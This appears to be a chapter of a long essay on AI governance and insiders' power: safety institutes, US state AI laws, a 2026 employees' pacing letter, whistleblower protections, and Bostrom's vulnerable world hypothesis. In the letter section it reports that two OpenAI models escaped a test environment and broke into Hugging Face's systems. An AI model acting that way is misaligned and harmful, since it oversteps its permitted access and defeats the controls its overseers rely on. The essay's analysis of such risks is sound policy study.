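Rotblat and Berg are famous because their efforts led to something. Many equally determined people have surely written letters that nobody answered, and books about how individuals change history rarely mention them. If 90% of successful organisers were persistent, and so were 90% of unsuccessful ones, persistence would not explain why some succeeded, but a reader who knew only about the successes might think it did. For the same reason, these cases are a poor guide to how likely the next organiser is to succeed.

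Szilard's secrecy pact is one well-documented failure, and Berg took part in another. In March 2015 he, David Baltimore (another organiser of Asilomar) and 16 colleagues published an appeal in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from altering the genes of human embryos to produce a child. Baltimore then chaired an international summit whose organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited.

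The organisers were more famous in 2015 than in 1974 and had 40 more years of experience. But the technique was cheaper and available in more countries, and a single scientist, He Jiankui, defeated the appeal by ignoring it. Chinese authorities imprisoned him, and the scandal may have strengthened the norm. Even so, organisers with the same skills got very different results because the situation had changed.

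### The UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI the same month, and in June it appointed him chair. Hogarth set out to hire researchers who could have worked at the leading companies, because the civil service had very few people able to examine a frontier model.

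The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had the authority that Hogarth lacked. He arranged an international summit at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. He also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The US government announced its own institute that week, and by November 2024 ten governments and blocs had joined an international network of such institutes.

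Sunak lost office in July 2024. The Labour government kept the institute he had created and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Geoffrey Irving, whose memo had urged DeepMind to scale up its language models, became the institute's chief scientist.

The institute started without legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers hadn't given it access to new models before launch. That changed later in the year, when it and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by the end of 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models. Hogarth and Sunak can take credit for the institute's early start and the quality of its staff, but probably not for government testing in general, since the Americans were only days behind.

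The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), may gain much more authority than the British one. According to Hashim and colleagues, a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them.

### Two state laws

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill in February 2024 that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Most of the industry opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

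Newsom then asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on their advice. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. The bill dropped the duty of care and shutdown requirement from Wiener's earlier bill. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Wiener's willingness to try again mattered because no other legislator had to take up the issue. But he also needed a governor who was willing to sign some form of regulation, and he won Newsom's support by requiring less of developers.

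Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former data scientist, wrote the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes. Their original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines and brought much of the text into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's adoption of rules similar to California's is an early sign of the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, though two states are far fewer than a third of the country.

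Olson's theory helps explain why more legislators don't do what Bores did. In November 2025, a political fund backed by Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would spend heavily to keep Bores out of Congress. Everyone in New York would share whatever safety the law provided, but only Bores faced the fund's advertisements. The fight presumably also gave him a reputation he couldn't have bought.

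It is too early to say whether either law has made AI safer. Anthropic wrote one risk framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another alongside it. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes the first as a submission for the law and the second as the one "for real". Ostrom would have asked who checks the document against what the company does. If nobody does, a legal duty to publish a plan doesn't ensure that the company follows it.

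The laws have had clearer effects on politics. When Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, they offered no federal safety rules in return. None of the three main federal bills of December 2026 would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift. Amodei now also opposes broad federal limits on what states may do. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal laws than a year earlier, partly because of the state laws.

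More states may follow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and many candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. But they could keep those promises without regulating frontier AI, so few legislators may follow Wiener and Bores.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

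On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

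Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that staff had circulated the petition across nearly a dozen firms. Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, and the group campaigned for the state law SB 53 before it helped with the petition.

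The letter's timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The wording also helped. The organisers asked for the ability to slow down later and avoided the word "pause", so people could sign without agreeing that it was time to stop or that AI might kill everyone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi, who strongly supports the letter, thought it went about as far as it could without losing signatures.

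In Granovetter's terms, a modest request lowers everyone's threshold. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

Collecting names before publication also means that nobody has to be the first to sign in public. On 2 August, the software developer Simon Willison reported a total of 1,324 names, only 17% more than at the launch, so most signatories had evidently been persuaded beforehand.

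The table shows figures that Zvi quotes from Andrew Trask. The percentages are rough because Trask counted names on the website on the first day and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | General statement about safety |

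Anthropic's figure is the least surprising, since its chief executive and several of its co-founders also signed, so employees risked very little by joining them. The 199 signatures from Google may be better evidence of individuals' readiness to act, though Google's head of AI safety and DeepMind's chief strategy officer were among the signatories. Meta's chief scientist signed the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

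John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge can reduce the mutual suspicion that leads to racing in the stag hunt. After 28 July, researchers at each company could be sure that senior people elsewhere shared their worry, and that those people were aware that they knew this. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing a mechanism without waiting for the government.

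Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed, writing "They could just stop". This is unfair to a researcher who can't stop a company, and too simple even for Amodei, since a company that stops alone may achieve little. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports the experts' usual answer, that the companies want a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold all of them to it at once. But Sinofsky has a point about sacrifice. Unlike the 11 scientists who signed Berg's letter, who named particular experiments and stopped doing them, the employees named no experiment and gave nothing up, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they would do when acting required a sacrifice.

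The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The letter's signatories had partly answered this by asking for an international effort, but none of the leading signatories was from a Chinese developer, so the letter created no common knowledge between the United States and China, where it matters most. Other critics suspected established companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. Employees could have the same motive as executives, because many of them own shares.

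It is hard to say how much the letter changed. Anthropic had already argued in June that the world needed a way to slow AI down, and Hassabis had called for an international standards body. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said on the day the letter was published that developers might have to pace AI, but he was talking about the Hugging Face attack. The staff may have influenced their leaders, or the leaders may have made it safe for the staff to sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described executives and employees reaching the same conclusion together after a summer of alarming advances.

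By December, two Democrats and one Republican in the House had taken up the request in a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act. It is the first bill to address pacing directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require developers to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs they use, and to maintain human oversight of AI research. Most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The bill would bind only American developers, whereas the employees asked for an international effort. The White House has so far offered only the voluntary accord and a 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors.

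President Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin points out that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have been among the Republican senators pushing for action on AI. If both voted to override, a third Republican senator would have to be willing to defy the president after only two colleagues had done so, and eight more would still have to follow.

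## Can insiders hold AI developers to account?

An employee who thinks her company is about to do something dangerous faces harder choices than the people who signed the July 2026 letter, most of whom risked little. She probably knows more about the company's plans than any regulator or journalist, but the company pays her salary and can replace her.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation people depend on gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Voice often works best when backed by a threat of exit, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who would have complained loudest leave first. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries,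 because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries and the state covered its losses.

An employee of an AI developer has at least four options.

| What she does | Exit or voice | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Objects internally | Voice | A superior who can change the decision and has a reason to listen |
| Refuses a task | Voice | Skills the company can't quickly replace, or colleagues who refuse too |
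| Resigns | Exit | Scarce skills, or an audience that hears why she left |
| Discloses what she knows | Voice | Evidence, an outsider with the power to act on it, and protection from retaliation |

A rail customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from bad trains, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds. Hirschman thought this could trap people in organisations that harm the public, because the worse the organisation gets, the more its members feel they must stay to prevent something worse still. A safety researcher can use this reasoning to justify staying every year, and will find it most convincing when the company is behaving worst.

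### Milgram's obedience experiments

Many people find it hard to refuse an order even when they have little to lose. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter instructed them to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time he answered wrongly, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) continued to the maximum voltage.

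In another version, each volunteer worked alongside two actors posing as volunteers. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers (10%) then continued to 450 volts. When Milgram instead gave the volunteer a minor task while somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to 450 volts. Much of the work at an AI developer is more like that minor task, since an engineer who cleans training data is several steps away from any harm the model does.

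Milgram explained obedience as an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of another person's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the result. People in Silicon Valley mean nearly the opposite when they call someone "agentic".

Later work has weakened some of these conclusions. When Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records in 2020, they found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were less likely to obey. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 70% of participants were ready to continue past that point, compared with 63% of those who had watched one other person refuse. That difference could easily be chance. Two refusals may have much more effect than one, as in Granovetter's crowd, but nobody should expect obedience in a company to fall from 65% to 10%.

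### Who exposes corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 came to light. The companies nearly always settled without admitting anything. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator (7%). The 17% represents 27 cases, so it was evidently calculated from fewer than 216 frauds. Employees did well because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders had to go looking for it.

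Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many also had to move to another industry or town. Several told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers had concealed their identities.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can collect 15–30% of what the government recovers. Three of the whistleblowers had received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and these rewards are more often available, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and for how hierarchical each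 industry was. The share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare than in other industries, so the rewards don't seem to have attracted more false accusations.

By contrast, they found no evidence that the protection against retaliation Congress introduced in 2002 had any effect. Their data end only two years later and include few employees, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect much from a law that only forbids retaliation.

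AI risk is also harder for an insider to report than fraud. A fraud has usually broken a law and cost somebody money. An employee who thinks her company's next model could escape human control may have no illegal act to report and no victim yet. Her colleagues may also disagree about the danger.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

People who write about individual judgement and catastrophe often mention two Soviet officers, one of whom is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and he didn't fully trust the system. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

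Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors could have waited a few minutes for ground radar, which would have shown no missiles. Some experts think they would have waited, and that Petrov therefore didn't prevent a war single-handedly. But relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad that autumn, and it was surely safer that Soviet leaders never had to make the decision.

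On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine B-59 surface, with Vasily Arkhipov on board. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and didn't know whether a war had begun. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo, and that Arkhipov helped to calm him down. There is little evidence for the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and only Arkhipov said no. The commander of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky gave the order, and accounts differ on whether the most dangerous moment came before or after B-59 surfaced.

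If the stories are broadly true, both men succeeded partly because of their positions. Petrov's job was to judge the alarm, and Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, so Savitsky had reason to listen to him. Each also had to hold out for only minutes or hours, whereas a developer that wants to train a model has months to find someone else if a researcher refuses.

### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

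OpenAI's directors had far more authority than most insiders. The company's non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Altman and Greg Brockman were two of its six directors. On 17 November 2023, the other four removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the staff and the public no examples.

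Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed their letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four lost their seats.

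The employees backed voice with a credible threat of exit, as Hirschman described, but they used it to defeat the board, whose job was to hold the chief executive to account. They had several possible reasons. They were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many admired Altman, and the board's silence gave them little reason to take its side.

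It is unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that product safety concerns hadn't led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The episode changed the board far more than how OpenAI developed AI. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, wrote in *The Economist* that May that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

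The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. They might have done better by explaining their reasons and winning over some senior employees beforehand, though this would have given Altman more chance to organise against them.

### The right to warn

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, the company said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

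OpenAI clearly changed its conduct in this case. Kokotajlo and the reporters had documents showing what the company was doing, and the company gave up very little by remedying it. Current employees also had a personal interest in the remedy, since they would have faced the same terms when they left.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that wasn't yet illegal. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

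Whistleblowers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarises their allegations, including that the company required staff to get its approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements with staff.

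These disclosures made it easier for employees to speak, but they didn't directly change what OpenAI trained or when. They probably had more effect on legislators, who within a year introduced the first whistleblower bills specific to AI companies. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used in his model of the race.

### The resignations of 2026

Several researchers have left AI companies in protest this year. One safety researcher left Anthropic to take up poetry, warning that the world was in peril, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. The same article reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September attracted the most attention, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found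 its safety efforts sincere, but left because he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

Coxon accepted that his resignation wouldn't slow the race but hoped to add an insider's voice to the warnings, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. In the fuller text of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he was optimistic that American laboratories could agree on a slower pace, because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement more feasible. He was less hopeful about a global race and thought that preventing one might take a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged researchers at the laboratories to use the moment to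 demand different conditions rather than stay quiet.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company and publicly supported Coxon. Axios quoted Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and his admission that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His statements may have been harder for the company to dismiss than Coxon's resignation, because he was responsible for much of its alignment work.

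Coxon had asked for roughly the kind of restraint that Amodei announced almost 12 weeks later, when he delayed training Anthropic's next model. But many others had asked for it too, and the summer's security incidents gave Amodei separate reasons to delay. Coxon's resignation added to the public debate, but there is no good evidence that it changed what Anthropic built.

Google's employees achieved more in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a protest letter, about a dozen resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. They were asking their employer to drop one specific project, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. After the protest, Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025. Other contractors continued the work on Maven, so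 the Pentagon still got the technology.

### Legal protection in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January, bars AI developers from retaliating against covered employees who warn about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law protects warnings made to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

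But late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, and it might well leave out a researcher like Coxon, who trained models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections and internal reporting requirements (Tam, *United States*).

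From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the general EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. A report must still concern a breach of the law, and it isn't clear how much the directive would help a researcher in San Francisco, where much AI development takes place.

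No American federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The most developed proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a failure to respond to a specific danger. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it is still pending. By 26 November, no House committee had taken up the House version or a wider package that includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its session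 ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think the bill is strong but might not protect evaluators whom developers hire to test frontier models, or employees who report breaches of state AI law. Both gaps matter more now than when Grassley wrote the bill, because developers face the 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors, and the main binding US rules on frontier AI are state laws.

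The bill also offers no rewards, though Dyck and colleagues found that rewards work better than protection alone. A reward based on fines under SB 53 wouldn't help much, because 15–30% of the maximum $1 million fine is only $150,000 to $300,000, and Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. Rewards under the False Claims Act could be much larger if a developer deceived the government about a model the government bought, but many dangerous decisions involve no such sale.

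Retaliation can be very hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, coworkers who can't tell what happened may decide to stay quiet. Anonymous disclosures to Congress may not be safe either. In July, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, described an allegation that Meta had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with his committee.

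None of these laws would have helped Coxon much, because he was objecting to companies openly racing, not exposing a secret.

### When the cautious people leave

If the people most worried about a company's conduct resign, those who remain will probably object less. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, the other leader, left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team. That August, Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that nearly half of the company's roughly 30 researchers on AGI safety had left. These departures look a lot like those of the Nigerian railway's most dissatisfied customers, who switched to trucks instead of pressing the railway to improve.

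The harm a resignation does depends on what the person could have done by staying. Suppose nine managers vote on releasing a model, and five are against it. If two of the five resign and their replacements favour release, the vote changes from 5–4 against to 6–3 in favour. But if the vote would have been 8–1 in favour, the lone objector loses little influence by leaving, and other people may learn something from her reasons.

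The person's job also matters. A company loses someone who might have caught a mistake when a safety researcher leaves, but when someone like Coxon leaves, it loses a person who was making its models more capable. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, so the industry kept his work even though OpenAI lost it.

People who stay to prevent something worse may be right, but they need a way to notice if they are wrong. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build the technology themselves. If employees at every leading company reason like this, they will all stay, and the companies will have the staff they need to keep racing. An employee could guard against misjudging this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests,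 and telling a trusted colleague.

### Disclosure as a unilateral act

A whistleblower acts on her own judgement in a way that affects everyone, so the unilateralist's curse applies to her too. Suppose a company's new model is safe, but each of its 200 employees has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87%.

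The harm depends heavily on whom they tell. If they report to an inspector who examines the model and wrongly upholds such complaints 5% of the time, the chance of a needless intervention is only about 4%, because the inspector would have to be wrong too. If an employee instead posts the model's weights or a dangerous technique online to prove her point, nobody can check her judgement before the damage is done. The curse is therefore a strong argument against leaking dangerous technology but a fairly weak one against reporting misconduct to someone with the authority to investigate.

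Insiders willing to report violations could also help rivals trust each other. Joseph Rotblat proposed a similar check on nuclear disarmament, which he called societal verification, in which every citizen would have the right and duty to report a government that secretly kept or built weapons. A developer that secretly broke a pause would need help from engineers, operators and managers. If 50 people knew and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 64%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of exposure would rise to 92%.

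In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a guaranteed penalty of 2 for racing made pausing at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. With a 64% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is about 1.3, and a developer should pause only if it is at least 72% confident that its rival will. With a 92% chance, the expected penalty is about 1.8, and the developer needs to be only about 15% confident. If individuals became even slightly more willing to report, a joint pause could therefore be much easier to keep.

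The employees may not act independently. The company could choose the 50 for their loyalty, or each might leave the reporting to somebody else, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Inspectors would also have to trust the reports. An engineer in China who exposed a secret training run to foreigners could go to prison, so American developers would probably have less confidence in Chinese insiders than in their own, and would need other ways to check on Chinese companies.

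## Would coordination be safer if individuals had less power?

The unilateralist's curse concerns well-meaning people who make mistakes, but some people intend harm. As destructive technology gets cheaper, one of them may be able to do as much damage as an army once could. The world might then be safer if individuals had less power, however ready they were to act. But someone would have to take and hold that power, and they might be more dangerous than the people who lost it.

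### If anyone could build a bomb

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could use Szilard's chain reaction to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could ask other physicists not to publish, but he would persuade few of them without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. If a government closed every physics department, the dismissed students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Once the method was public, some people would destroy cities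 out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. The world is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. A few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

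Suppose one person in a million would use such a technology if they could, and a single use would be a catastrophe. If *N* people can use it and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999999^*N*.

| People able to attack | Expected number of attackers | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

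People are equally malicious in every row, and only the number with the power to attack changes. Making people kinder would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of attackers prevents a disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, a halving covers log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4 of that scale, or about 7.5%.

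Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is less worried. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that mass destruction was becoming easier for small groups and warned against relying too much on governance.

### Which dangers come from individuals?

Taking power from individuals would help with only some of the vulnerabilities that Bostrom describes.

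| Type | Who causes the disaster | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups | A few people want mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can build |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Each gains by acting, or fears what a rival will do first | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | A great many people or companies | Each gains a little from doing something slightly harmful | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
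| 0 | Nobody on purpose | Everyone would agree to go ahead, having missed a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen belongs in the first row, and the race between AI developers, which Bostrom uses as an example, belongs in the second. Monitoring ordinary citizens does not slow that race. It might even make things worse, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people.

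With few actors, on the other hand, changing a few minds can matter a great deal. Bostrom points out that a first strike would be much less worrying if the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Improving relations that much would be hard, but easier than reforming nearly every potential terrorist.

Relying on goodwill is hardest when millions of people each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the world. If the threshold were 1%, making people twice as altruistic would raise it to 2%, which would avert disaster only if the saving were between 1% and 2%.

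He concludes that protecting against the whole range of dangers would require two things no government now has: preventive policing good enough to stop almost any small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they would much rather not.

### What near-perfect policing would involve

If ten million people could cause a catastrophe and ten of them were likely to try, police would need to stop 99.9% of attempts to keep the chance of even one succeeding to about 1%. If each attack destroyed only one city, stopping nine in ten would save most of the targeted cities. The case for extreme surveillance therefore depends on how much damage a single successful attack could do.

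Bostrom describes a hypothetical extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send a drone. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 8,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people are plotting an attack, and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and the crime is so rare that there would be few examples to train the system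 on.

Governments couldn't safely wait for the danger to appear, because a surveillance system takes years to build and they might get only days of warning. Bostrom suggests that they could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", and that having it would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it.

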